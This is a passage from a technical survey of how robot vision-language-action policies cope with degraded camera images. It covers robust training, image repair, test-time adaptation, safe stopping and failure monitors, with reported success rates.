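Xie and colleagues argue that clean and degraded inputs pull training in different directions. To place a cup precisely, a policy has to respond to fine detail, while noise rewards it for ignoring fine detail. Their method, STRONG-VLA, therefore trains on degraded inputs first and clean ones afterwards:

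$$\theta^1 = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\omega}\,\ell(\theta;\,\omega(x)), \qquad \theta^2 = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell(\theta;\,x)\ \text{ starting from } \theta^1$$

where $x$ is a demonstration, $\omega$ a perturbation and $\ell$ the usual imitation loss. The first stage lasts 50,000 steps and covers instructions before images. In each part, the perturbations become more frequent and more severe over three phases. A score from 0 to 1 measures severity: for noise and colour it is the size of the pixel change relative to the image, for blocked views the share of the image covered, and for rotations and shifts the share of the permitted maximum. The second stage lasts 8,000 steps, with a tenth of the learning rate so that the policy keeps most of what it learned in the first.

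The benefit is much larger for language than for vision. The paper reports that OpenVLA gained 12.6 points on the perturbations it was trained on, the average of 21.0 points for instructions and 4.2 for images. On images, OpenVLA-OFT gained 2.2 points and π0 gained 6.3. π0's largest single improvement was on shifted images, from 52.5% to 88.8%.

Separating the stages made little difference for vision. When Xie and colleagues mixed clean and perturbed data in a single stage, OpenVLA succeeded in 51.1% of trials with the trained image perturbations, against 51.3% for STRONG-VLA. They also compared the gradients, the directions in which clean and perturbed data push the network's weights. In unmodified OpenVLA, the cosine similarity between them was 0.09 for instructions and 0.51 for images. A positive value means a small step that helps with one kind of data also tends to help with the other,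 so there is no outright conflict for images. The clean stage still helped, since training on perturbations alone gave 45.0% success on the trained image perturbations, below the unmodified policy's 47.0%.

The held-out visual test uses four kinds of noise that also appeared in training, but here the noise varies from frame to frame. Average success changed by +0.1 points for OpenVLA, −0.6 for OpenVLA-OFT and +0.6 for π0. But this noise had barely affected the unmodified policies. The unmodified OpenVLA succeeded in 68.6% of trials with the noise and 70.3% without it, so there was very little lost performance to recover.

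STRONG-VLA's version of OpenVLA succeeded in 65.0% of trials at the noise level of its main test, but in only 1.0% at RobustVLA's stronger level ($\sigma = 0.27$), compared with 60.9% for RobustVLA. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to the stronger noise in RobustVLA's training. Training on a type of corruption evidently doesn't guarantee protection against stronger versions of it. Under colour changes, however, STRONG-VLA succeeded in 93.3% of trials on π0, compared with 69.5% for RobustVLA. The RobustVLA figures match those in Guo and colleagues' paper to the decimal, so Xie and colleagues probably took them from it instead of running new trials.

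A small test ran OpenVLA-OFT on a real AIRBOT Play arm, with ten trials per condition on each of two tasks. STRONG-VLA raised successes from 29 to 42 out of 60 across colour changes, rotated images and frame-by-frame noise. With clean images, successes fell from 18 to 16 out of 20, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Training for a known condition

When Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on altered scenes, it got better at handling other changes as well as moved cameras. Its total success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 78.6% to 89.3% under image noise and from 68.7% to 77.6% with new object layouts. Success under changed lighting (92.7% to 94.9%) and backgrounds (91.0% to 93.9%) was already high, so it had little room to rise.

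VLA-ZO, by Kim and colleagues, needs far less data. The 40 LIBERO tasks take place in five scenes, and the method uses one demonstration from each, rendered under the new condition. It trains a small add-on to the action head with 1.25 million parameters, using predictions alone. Ordinary training works backwards through the network to find how each weight affects the loss. VLA-ZO instead nudges the add-on's weights $\lambda$ in $q$ random directions $z_j$ and measures the loss on either side:

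$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{\mathcal{L}(\lambda+\varepsilon z_j)-\mathcal{L}(\lambda-\varepsilon z_j)}{2\varepsilon}\; z_j$$

This needs about 28 GiB of memory for a batch of 64 images, no more than running the policy on them, while ordinary training needs 55 GiB. It would normally be very slow, but the vision-language part of the network never changes, so the program can compute its output once per image and reuse it. With 64 directions, that cut the adaptation time for π0.5 from nearly 43 hours to 78 minutes.

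The gain was larger the farther the scene camera had moved. Success rose from 86.2% to 87.6% after a small shift, from 51.4% to 66.4% after a medium one and from 7.2% to 36.8% after a large one. It rose from 49.2% to 55.8% when the medium shift was combined with blur, and from 49.0% to 60.8% when it was combined with new lighting. Each condition has its own add-on, so the robot would also need a way to detect when to switch. Kim and colleagues do not report how the adapted policies perform from the original viewpoint.

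### Has the policy only learned the test?

Most of these policies were tested on the same kinds of change they were trained on. The table separates those results from results on changes not included in training. Each cell gives the success rate before and after training, in percent.

| Training | Practised changes | Changes left out | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustVLA on π0 | Six image faults: 62.6 → 90.0 | Push on the arm: 37.1 → 40.8 | 96.0 → 95.5 |
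| RobustVLA, output term only | Five action faults: 44.5 → 52.8 | Six image faults: 62.6 → 62.0 | 96.0 → 96.0 |
| STRONG-VLA on OpenVLA | Image perturbations: 47.0 → 51.3 | Frame-by-frame noise: 68.6 → 68.6 | 70.3 → 69.3 |
| STRONG-VLA on OpenVLA-OFT | Image perturbations: 92.8 → 95.0 | Frame-by-frame noise: 95.6 → 95.0 | 96.5 → 95.8 |
| STRONG-VLA on π0 | Image perturbations: 84.7 → 91.0 | Frame-by-frame noise: 91.4 → 92.0 | 89.8 → 92.5 |
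| OpenVLA-OFT on altered LIBERO-Plus scenes | Moved camera: 55.6 → 92.8 | Arm start pose: 21.7 → 30.3 | not reported |
| VLA-ZO on π0.5 | Moved camera: 48.3 → 63.6 | not tested | not reported |

This evidence largely supports the objection. The large gains are all on changes that were included in training. The only perturbation that Guo and colleagues name as absent from RobustVLA's training is the push on the arm, which isn't a visual change. Their output-only version is a better test of transfer to vision because it was trained without altered images. Its success rate rose by 20 points with black and white pixels but fell by 11 with shifted images, and its average over the six image faults hardly changed.

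The benefits of training can carry over to closely related changes, though. The policy retrained on LIBERO-Plus scenes performed better with camera paths from outside the benchmark, and blackout training helped when the same camera's images froze. The objection doesn't apply to StableVLA, which was trained without corrupted images.

If engineers know how a robot's images will degrade, they partly want the policy to learn the test conditions. In a warehouse with one dim aisle, they can record demonstrations there, and the policy doesn't have to cope with fog. If the robot will face unknown faults, a fairer test would use whole families of degradation left out of training, such as dirty lenses for a policy trained on noise. It would also use stronger degradation than was used in training.

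The cost on clean images is small where researchers measured it, at most one point in the simulated tests of RobustVLA and STRONG-VLA.

### Pretraining and world-action models

Broad pretraining can make a policy more robust even to changes it wasn't trained on, but the effect is hard to isolate. Fei and colleagues note that π0 and π0-FAST, which were trained on diverse data, hold up comparatively well under several kinds of change. OpenVLA was also trained on a large collection of robot data but did far worse, and the policies differ in more than their training data.

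Developers of world-action models often start from a network pretrained to generate images or video, and some expect its knowledge of how scenes change to help with control. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, separated the effect of the pretrained network from that of the training goal. The table gives the policies' success rates in percent on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus variants. Within each row, the architecture and data stay the same and only the training goal changes. In the last column, the policy learned to predict a compact description of the future image instead of generating the image itself. The part that makes this prediction is removed after training, so the policy runs no slower.

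| Pretrained network | Movements only | Also generating future images | Also predicting future features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan, a video generator | 45.6 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Ovis-U1, an image editor | 61.4 | 65.3 | 80.0 |
| DINOv2-L, an image encoder | 68.3 | not run | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, a vision-language model | 77.0 | not run | 81.1 |

Learning about the future made every policy more robust. But the vision-language policy trained on movements alone outperformed both world-action models that generated images, so the results don't support the idea that world-action models are more robust as a class. Yu and colleagues caution that the policies also differ in architecture, so differences in their robustness can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

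Predicting future features clearly outperformed generating images with Ovis-U1, whichever kind of features the policy predicted. Its advantage over generating video with Wan depended on the kind of features. The table shows the best of three versions, and another scored 55.6%, about the same as generating video. Yu and colleagues picked the best version using scores from this same benchmark, which probably inflates its score a little. Three training runs of that version all scored between 64.3% and 65.0%, so luck in training doesn't explain its lead.

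The benefit also depended on the kind of change. For Qwen3.5-2B, new backgrounds accounted for 50 of the 62 additional successes, while success with moved cameras, new lighting and image noise rose by about one point each. For Ovis-U1, replacing image generation with feature prediction raised success from 57.9% to 83.8% with moved cameras and from 68.6% to 91.9% with image noise. The same replacement barely helped Wan with moved cameras (24.2% to 25.4%). Qwen3.5-2B reached 80.0% with moved cameras without training to predict the future.

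## Repairing the image or adapting the policy at run time

Training prepares a policy for the faults that engineers expect. While the robot is working, a program can also repair the camera image before the policy receives it, or change some of the policy's weights, which is called test-time adaptation. Image repair leaves the weights unchanged. HOMEWARD repairs images by correcting the view when a camera has moved, and other repair methods deal with noise, blocked views or clutter.

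Both approaches avoid retraining the policy beforehand, but they still need preparation. A repair network, for example, usually trains on the kinds of fault it will later remove.

### A network that restores corrupted images

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues built the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT) to undo the faults they had simulated in their tests of π0.5 and SmolVLA. It sits between the camera and the policy. For its training data, they ran policies on clean images and kept one successful run for each of 10 LIBERO-Long tasks and 50 Meta-World tasks. A program then corrupted the frames, which gave 48,660 pairs of a corrupted image $x'$ and its clean original $x$. Each benchmark has its own repair network $G$, trained to minimise

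$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\lVert x - G(x')\rVert_1 + \big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x, G(x'))\big) + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the repaired image and the original. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The last term comes from a second network trained to distinguish repaired images from real ones, and it falls when that network classifies repaired images as real. This term discourages the blurry edges that training on pixel differences alone tends to produce.

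The table gives success rates in percent, without and with repair.

| Fault | π0.5, LIBERO-Long | SmolVLA, LIBERO-Long | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58 → 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33 → 41 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 28 → 35 |
| Lines over 20% of the image | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20 → 41 |
| Lines over 50% of the image | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 21 → 32 |
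| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40 → 43 |

The largest recovery was π0.5's under the dense lines, where success rose from 2% to 87%. The lines leave intact rows of pixels between them, from which the network can reconstruct much of what is missing. The black square hides everything in the area it covers, yet success still returned to 89%. The network had trained on the same ten tasks, in which objects start in much the same places each time, so it may have filled them in where they usually are. A test with the hidden object in an unusual place would show whether it did.

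Repair can also make a policy perform worse. It lowered π0.5's success under Gaussian noise by 8 points and SmolVLA's success on clean images by 10 or 11 points. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that smaller policies are less robust to the subtle changes that reconstruction leaves in an image.

Whether to leave the repair on all the time depends on how often faults occur. If repair costs $c$ points on clean images and gains $g$ points on average on faulty ones, it pays off only when the share of runs with a fault exceeds

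$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

If the five faults are equally common, the table's figures imply that this share is 3% for π0.5, 52% for SmolVLA on Meta-World and 88% for SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues propose running the repair only when a program detects a corruption. CRT takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per image.

A repair network doesn't have to harm clean images. Fang and colleagues trained theirs on data that included 10% clean images, and π0.5 still succeeded with it in all 40 clean trials on the real arm. The network repairs both camera images in 1.3 milliseconds.

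### Repair without a trained network

In LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues tried a much simpler repair on X-VLA, using 300 cases of the benchmark's noise event, which also blocks part of the image. Their program estimates the noise in each image and checks for nearly black rectangles. A quality gate triggers the repair if the noise estimate reaches 12 brightness steps out of 255 or the rectangles cover at least 3.5% of the image.

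The program then fills the rectangles with colours from their surroundings, a technique called inpainting. It smooths the noise with a bilateral filter, which gives most weight to neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so keeps strong edges fairly sharp. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Processing | No event | With event | Gain with event, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
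| None | 66.7 | 40.7 | |
| Repair at every prediction | 68.3 | 47.3 | +6.7 (2.3 to 11.0) |
| Repair only when the gate triggers | 67.0 | 47.7 | +7.0 (3.0 to 11.3) |

Repair clearly helped, but the gate had no measurable effect on success. The difference between repair with and without the gate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 4.0. This repair did not noticeably harm X-VLA when no event occurred, so there was little harm for the gate to prevent. The gate would matter much more with a repair like CRT on SmolVLA.

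Gated repair turned 33 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures. Even after repair, success was 19 points lower with the event than without it. Inpainting fills a hole from its edges, so it can't restore an object entirely inside the hole, and smoothing removes some real detail along with the noise. The program would also miss a greasy smear or a water drop, because it detects only dark rectangles.

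### Editing out distractions

An image can also mislead a policy when nothing is wrong with the camera, for example because the table is cluttered or the wall has a new colour. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, introduced BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA") for such cases. It edits only those irrelevant regions that affect the policy's movements, in three steps:

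1. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, receives the first image and the instruction and lists the objects and backgrounds that don't matter for the task. A segmentation model marks their pixels.
2. The program blurs one irrelevant object at a time, or adds noise to a background region, and runs the policy again. It measures how far the predicted hand movement shifts:

$$\Delta(r) = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\lVert p_t^{k}-\tilde{p}_t^{\,k}\rVert$$

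Here $p_t^k$ is the commanded change in hand position for the original image, and $\tilde{p}_t^{\,k}$ is the corresponding change for the image with region $r$ altered. The sum covers $K$ sampled predictions and the $T$ actions in each chunk.

3. If the shift reaches 2 mm for an object or 1 mm for a background, the program removes the object by inpainting or gives the background a neutral colour.

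Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a real WidowX arm. In an uncluttered scene, OpenVLA always succeeded in putting an eggplant in a pot. Distractions cut its success rate to about 60%, and BYOVLA raised it by 20 to 25 percentage points. With Octo, a much smaller policy, BYOVLA restored the success rate on a carrot task to about its level without extra objects, which was 67%.

Removing every irrelevant object from the image did not achieve this with Octo. Octo's training images often contained clutter, so an image of a table with the clutter edited out may resemble them less than a cluttered one does. With OpenVLA, removing everything irrelevant worked about as well as selective editing.

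The query to GPT-4o takes just under three seconds, and the remaining steps take about two. Octo could make 26 predictions in those two seconds. Hancock and colleagues therefore normally chose the regions to edit once, at the start of a trial, and assumed the scene would stay still. Repeating the full procedure at every step brought no further benefit in their static scenes.

BYOVLA does little against most other faults. Judging by Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA results, it raised π0's average success over 17 perturbations by only 1.4 points. Many of those perturbations, such as image noise or a push on the arm, leave nothing for it to edit out.

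*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the repeated policy runs. It keeps the objects named in the instruction and inpaints objects from a list of likely distractors. It does this once per trial, then overlays the cleaned regions on each new image and restores the robot's current appearance on top. In simulation, with 18 distractors that resembled the target, the method raised π0's success rate at putting a spoon on a towel from 43.0% to 77.5%. On a task with a carrot and a plate, it consistently lowered success. Song and colleagues suspect that the policies benefited from some clutter in that task, and that inpainting sometimes distorted the scene.

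Both editing methods create a physical risk. An object that a program paints out of the image is still on the table, but the policy can no longer see it to steer around it. If the program fills edited regions from a stored clean background, even a person's hand that enters one of those regions could disappear from the policy's view.

### How SALT adapts the policy

Test-time adaptation needs a target other than demonstrations, since nobody provides them while the robot is working. In SALT (Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories), Lee and colleagues use a plan the policy has already made as the target.

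In this experiment, SmolVLA predicts $H = 50$ actions at a time, and the robot executes $E = 8$ before the next image. The other 42 cover the same moments as the first 42 actions of the next prediction. If the image blurs in between, the leftover actions still come from a clear view. SALT uses them as the target:

$$Y_t = A_{t-1}[E:H]$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the previous chunk. It then works as follows:

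1. The policy predicts a provisional chunk from the new image, and a gate compares this image with the last one.
2. As long as the gate hasn't triggered, the robot executes the provisional chunk as usual.
3. Once the gate triggers, SALT adjusts the policy so that its prediction from the degraded image moves closer to $Y_t$. It does the same at every later prediction in the trial.
4. The adjusted policy predicts again from the same image. The robot executes the first $E$ actions, and the rest become the next target.

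The adjustment uses the same flow-matching loss as the policy's original training. In SmolVLA's convention, $\tau = 0$ is the finished movement and $\tau = 1$ is pure noise $\epsilon$, the reverse of the order in π0:

$$X_\tau = (1-\tau)Y_t + \tau\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\,\lVert v_{\theta,\phi}(X_\tau, o_t) - (\epsilon - Y_t)\rVert^2$$

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} - \alpha\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\phi_{t-1})$$

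The loss counts only the actions that overlap. SALT keeps the original weights $\theta$ fixed and changes only $\phi$, a set of 2,560 scale factors in SmolVLA's action head or 24,576 in GR00T N1.7's. Each factor can strengthen a component of the network by at most 16% or weaken it by at most 14%. SALT takes five update steps per prediction, where $\alpha$ sets the size of each step, and discards all changes at the end of the trial.

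The gate needs no examples of faults. For each image patch $i$, it measures how much the features have changed since the last prediction, as one minus their cosine similarity. It then compares this change $d_i$ with the usual change in clean runs:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{d_i - m_i}{s_i},\,0,\,10\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is the median change for that patch in 20 clean runs and $s_i$ measures its normal spread. The clip function limits each value to the range 0 to 10. The gate triggers when $S$ exceeds 0.9 times the highest score from clean runs set aside during calibration.

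### What SALT recovers

Lee and colleagues tested SALT on LIBERO-Long with heavy corruption of both camera images. The corruption started 30% to 70% of the way through a task and lasted until the end. The table gives success rates in percent without and with SALT, from 200 trials per cell.

| Corruption | SmolVLA | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 → 70.5 | 81.5 → 82.0 |
| Motion blur | 63.0 → 68.5 | 76.5 → 78.5 |
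| Gaussian blur | 25.0 → 43.0 | 46.0 → 55.5 |
| Zoom blur | 29.0 → 42.0 | 53.0 → 63.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.5 → 58.5 | 40.0 → 54.0 |
| Fog | 46.0 → 54.0 | 78.0 → 78.5 |
| Average of the five | 43.9 → 53.2 | 58.7 → 66.0 |

SmolVLA's average rose from 54.0% to 60.4% when the wrist image stayed clean. Lee and colleagues also state that LIBERO-Plus corrupts only the scene image.

The choice of target matters more than updating itself. Replacing the leftover actions with the policy's own current prediction slightly lowered the average for both policies, to 42.9% and 56.8%. The strongest competing method samples 16 chunks and picks one that fits the previous plan. It reached 46.0% and 63.1%, but took 24 to 34 times as long per prediction as the unmodified policy.

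On a real SO-101 arm, SmolVLA attempted three multi-stage tasks. The disruptions were digital blur, digital fog, switching off the lights and covering the overhead camera with a mesh. Average task progress, which gives credit for completed stages, rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Complete successes rose from 21 to 47 out of 240. With clean images, the unmodified policy had completed half of its trials.

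The gate makes many mistakes. With SmolVLA, it triggered in 26.5% of clean trials. With GR00T, it had fewer false alarms (12.5%) but missed most cases of motion blur and fog. False alarms did little harm, because an update towards a good plan changes little. Without the gate, SmolVLA averaged 54.5% under corruption and 69.5% on clean images, so the gate mainly saves time.

On a data-centre graphics card, a SmolVLA prediction takes 135 milliseconds without an update and 559 with one. The robot has to wait for the new chunk, and the eight actions it then carries out last only 400 milliseconds at 20 per second. During a lasting fault, the arm would therefore stand still more than half the time. The simulated results don't include these pauses.

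### Why SALT needs a plan from before the fault

When the image first degraded, the leftover actions were typically half as far from what the policy would have predicted from a clean image as its new prediction was (0.64 against 1.29 in the policy's own units). Shifting the leftover actions by four actions erased the benefit, and so did using the plan from another trial of the same task.

The last clean plan soon runs out. At 20 actions a second, SmolVLA's 42 leftover actions last about 2.1 seconds and GR00T's eight last 0.4 seconds. After that, each target comes from the adjusted policy's own predictions on degraded images. These later updates still help. The full method raised SmolVLA's average to 53.2%, compared with 45.5% for a single update when the gate triggered. Skipping only the update at the moment of the fault gave 48.9%.

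If the fault is there from the start, no clean plan exists. Lee and colleagues tested this case with updates at every prediction, and success barely changed, from 32.5% to 32.9%. SALT therefore can't help a robot that starts work with a dirty lens. If the lens gets dirty during a task, SALT can help only until that task ends, because it then discards its adjustments and the next task begins with a degraded image.

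Adaptation has more usable information when corruption develops slowly, because the early plans come from nearly clean images. When corruption built up over eight predictions from the start of the trial, updating at every prediction raised the success rate from 37.6% to 46.0%. The gate is poorly suited to such cases because it is designed to detect sudden changes.

The gate would miss a frozen image, because repeated images produce no change in the features and the formula ignores changes that are smaller than usual. A separate monitor such as ActFovea would have to detect the repetition. SALT also can't correct a plan that has become wrong. If someone moves the cup just as the image blurs, the update pulls the policy towards the cup's old position.

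Some policies have no leftover plan at all. With OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, for example, the robot normally executes every predicted action.

### Other signals for adaptation

A policy that predicts future images can also be adapted by comparing its predictions with the real images that arrive a moment later. In *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) update such a policy whenever its sampled actions agree unusually well. On LIBERO-Plus, this raised average success from 49.3% to 52.1% for a version already trained on the benchmark's changes. For the version without that training, average success rose only from 39.8% to 40.3%, and success under image noise fell by 1.1 points. This kind of adaptation seems to add to robust training rather than replace it. Trials with the updates took about 1.3 times as long.

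Updating a policy while it controls the robot carries a further risk, because a bad update changes the robot's next movements and therefore the images that could reveal the mistake. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests each update on a copy of the policy while the old version keeps control of the robot, and adopts the update only if it improves the prediction of later images. This check raised average success on a simulated WidowX arm by 3.2 points over adaptation without it, but the benefit varied between tasks and robots.

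Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models*, leave the policy unchanged and train a small module that corrects its action scores using delayed feedback. Together with voting over altered images, this raised success on LIBERO by 7.4%.

### Choosing a run-time remedy

These methods solve different problems, so their gains aren't comparable. Their requirements and costs are easier to set side by side.

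| Remedy | What engineers need beforehand | Added delay | Success on clean images (%) | Contact or force measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | Clean frames from the same tasks, and examples of the faults | 10–50 ms per image | π0.5: 90 → 89; SmolVLA: 43 → 33 and 58 → 47 | No |
| Gated denoising and inpainting | Thresholds for noise and dark rectangles | 9 ms without the event, 49 ms with it | X-VLA: 66.7 → 67.0 | No |
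| BYOVLA | Example lists of irrelevant objects, and thresholds | About 5 s at the start | Not reported | No |
| SALT | 20 clean runs | 425 ms (SmolVLA) or 584 ms (GR00T) per update | SmolVLA: 71.5 → 70.5; GR00T: 81.5 → 82.0 | No |

A trained repair network is the better choice for a known fault that may be present from the start, such as lines from a bad cable. SALT suits an unexpected fault that begins suddenly during a task, if the task allows the robot to pause.

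The last column shows a serious gap, because a remedy can raise the success rate while making the arm more dangerous. Suh and colleagues found this when they replaced the features of a black scene image with an average. A repair network could cause the same problem by producing a plausible but wrong scene, and SALT could do so by keeping the arm on an outdated plan. Zhang and colleagues say that their success rates can't establish that a policy is safe to deploy.

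## Detecting failing vision and stopping safely

A VLA policy keeps producing movements no matter how bad its images are, so a separate program, called a monitor, has to detect the problem and choose a response.

| Response | Suitable situation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A brief fault, such as one dropped frame | The fault lasts longer than expected |
| Slow down | A doubtful image in a scene that isn't changing | A slow arm can still go to the wrong place |
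| Repair the image | A fault that leaves enough of the scene visible | The repaired image looks plausible but is wrong |
| Ask for help | A lasting fault, with a person available | The arm needs a safe way to wait |
| Stop | No reliable view remains | Stopping causes harm of its own |

Let $p$ be the probability that continuing causes harm, $H$ the size of that harm and $S$ the expected harm from stopping. Stopping is the better choice when

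$$p\,H > S$$

If a collision does 100 units of harm and a stop does 1, the robot should stop once $p$, the probability of a collision if it continues, exceeds 1%. If the stop does 30 units of harm, the threshold rises to 30%. Because the harm from stopping varies during a task, a single alarm threshold can't suit every moment.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping delays the task slightly if the gripper is empty and above a clear table. If the gripper is holding a pan of hot oil, a sudden stop can spill the oil and leave the pan wherever it was, perhaps over someone's hand. If the arm has pinned a hand against the table, holding its position keeps up the pressure. Cutting the power can make some grippers drop what they are holding.

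Stopping also takes distance. An arm moving at speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$ and deceleration $a$, travels

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it comes to rest. At 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², that is 11 cm. Harder braking shortens the distance but spills more oil.

In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without causing harm. If a robot arm is holding a hot pan, the safe state might be the pan resting on a heatproof stand at a measured position, which the arm can reach using its joint readings alone. This works only if the stand and the path to it are clear, so someone has to plan the safe state before the task begins and keep the area clear.

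### Comparing the image with the arm's movement

*ActFovea* uses joint readings to check the cameras. If the readings show that the hand has moved 5 cm to the left, the gripper in the image should have moved too. At each prediction, the monitor works as follows:

1. It calculates from the joint readings and recent actions where the gripper should appear in each image and how it should move.
2. It locates the gripper in the actual image and compares the two. It also checks the image's timestamp and looks for repeated images.
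3. It combines the results into a risk score between 0 and 1:

$$R_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(\beta\,\bar r_t + (1-\beta)\,r_t + p^{\text{cam}}_t + p^{\text{lag}}_t + p^{\text{cal}}_t,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the current mismatch and $\bar r_t$ its running average. The three penalties cover missing camera data, delay and calibration errors.

4. Fixed rules identify the type of fault and choose a response, such as a repair, a shorter movement or a stop.
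5. If it repairs the image, the monitor checks the direction, size and smoothness of the resulting action chunk before the robot executes it.

One of the test faults was a half-transparent checker pattern over part of both camera images. If the pattern $Q$ has opacity $\alpha$, each affected pixel is $P = (1-\alpha)X + \alpha Q$, and the original pixel is

$$X = \frac{P-\alpha Q}{1-\alpha}$$

The monitor estimates $Q$ and $\alpha$ by comparing the first affected image with the last clean one. It shifts late images towards the position that the joint readings predict.

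The table gives π0's success rates in percent on LIBERO, with 2,000 runs per cell. It includes two simpler safeguards: one pauses the arm whenever images are old or repeated, and the other takes new images more often.

| Condition | π0 alone | Pause on old images | More frequent images | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 93.0 | 93.1 | 91.7 | 93.8 |
| Checker pattern | 49.3 | 48.5 | 32.4 | 90.3 |
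| Images three frames late | 76.2 | 0.0 | 70.7 | 86.0 |
| Drift added to the actions | 83.1 | 84.9 | 89.9 | 90.1 |

ActFovea recovered nearly all the success lost to the pattern and about 60% of the success lost to delay. Pausing the arm whenever an image was old reduced success to zero under a constant delay, because every image was old and the arm never started moving.

When both cameras froze, ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 runs. Stopping lost few successes, since π0 alone completed only 3% of those tasks. After detecting the freeze, the robot executed two more small actions on average, compared with 259 when the researchers removed the stopping rule. The robot may take one small step backwards before it holds still. The gripper keeps its last command, so it shouldn't release an object.

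The two actions are counted from when the freeze was detected, not from when the image froze. The test measured commanded movement rather than contact or force, so it doesn't show that every stop was harmless. The paper provides no formal guarantee against collisions.

All the tests took place in simulation, with fixed weights and thresholds. The same settings could cause false alarms on an arm that vibrates more or a camera with a less regular frame rate. Repeated images may be easier to detect on real hardware, since sensor noise makes each live image slightly different. The pattern repair needs clean images at the start of the task, and it can't recover anything behind an opaque patch, where $\alpha = 1$ and the formula divides by zero. The tests did not include blur, darkness or a moved camera.

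### Which fault should someone fix first?

A risk score doesn't tell a technician whether to clean the lens or switch on a lamp. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, estimate how much each correction would help. If $r(c)$ is the probability of failure with a set of image faults $c$, the benefit of removing fault $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = r(c) - r(c^{\setminus k})$$

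where $c^{\setminus k}$ is the same set without $k$. The scene and instruction stay the same.

OpenVLA, for example, failed in 85% of simulated runs with altered light alone and in 96% with a moved camera alone. With both faults present, the model estimated that failure risk would fall by 0.04 if the light were corrected, by 0.19 if the camera were corrected, and by 0.86 if both were, close to the measured 0.85. Either fault alone is usually enough to make the policy fail, so a technician who tried one correction at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

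The model finds these values without running the policy again. It converts the current image and instruction into one set of numbers for the scene and another for the faults, which has a separate block for each known fault. To imitate removing a fault, the model sets that fault's block to zero, and a small network predicts the risk again. During training, one penalty pushes each block towards zero when its fault is absent, and another is meant to keep information about the faults out of the scene numbers.

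Sobolewski and colleagues trained and tested the model on 2,500 simulated runs per policy. They compared its estimates with those of general vision-language models, which received example images and rated each fault's responsibility from 0 to 10. The table gives the average error in $\Delta_k$, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points of failure risk.

| Model | OpenVLA, one fault / several | π0.5, one fault / several |
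|---|---|---|
| Attribution model | 0.095 / 0.101 | 0.019 / 0.064 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.207 / 0.237 | 0.332 / 0.252 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.245 / 0.292 | 0.336 / 0.307 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.246 / 0.308 | 0.405 / 0.310 |

This comparison favours the attribution model, which learned from the policies' own failure rates. A general model might rank the faults correctly but use the 0–10 scale differently. For π0.5, choosing the fault that Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol rated highest lost only 0.026 of the possible risk reduction on average, compared with 0.005 for the attribution model. The correct answers are also averages over all runs with the same faults, so the errors don't measure how well the model judges an individual scene.

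The hardware test used π0.5 on a Franka arm that had to put a cube in a bowl, with 25 runs in each of six conditions. The estimated benefit of removing the problem was 0.96 for near-darkness, 0.56 for fog, 0.27 for blur and 0.03 for an extra object. The measured values were 0.96, 0.56, 0.24 and 0.04. They match the estimates partly because they include the runs used for training. In one demonstration, the predicted risk fell after someone restored the light, and the robot finished the task.

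The model is much worse at predicting failures when the images are clean. Sobolewski and colleagues measured the probability that a failed run receives a higher risk score than a successful one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. In simulated OpenVLA runs, this probability was 0.92 with faults and 0.51 without them when the model scored the first image. With clean images, it reached only 0.72 even at the last image. The model therefore mainly detects harmful image conditions and will miss many failures that have another cause. It also needs labelled examples of every fault it has to assess.

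### Warning signs inside the policy

Another group of monitors looks for signs of failure in the policy's own features. In SAFE, a small network converts these features into a failure score at each time step. The alarm sounds when the score exceeds

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q_\alpha$$

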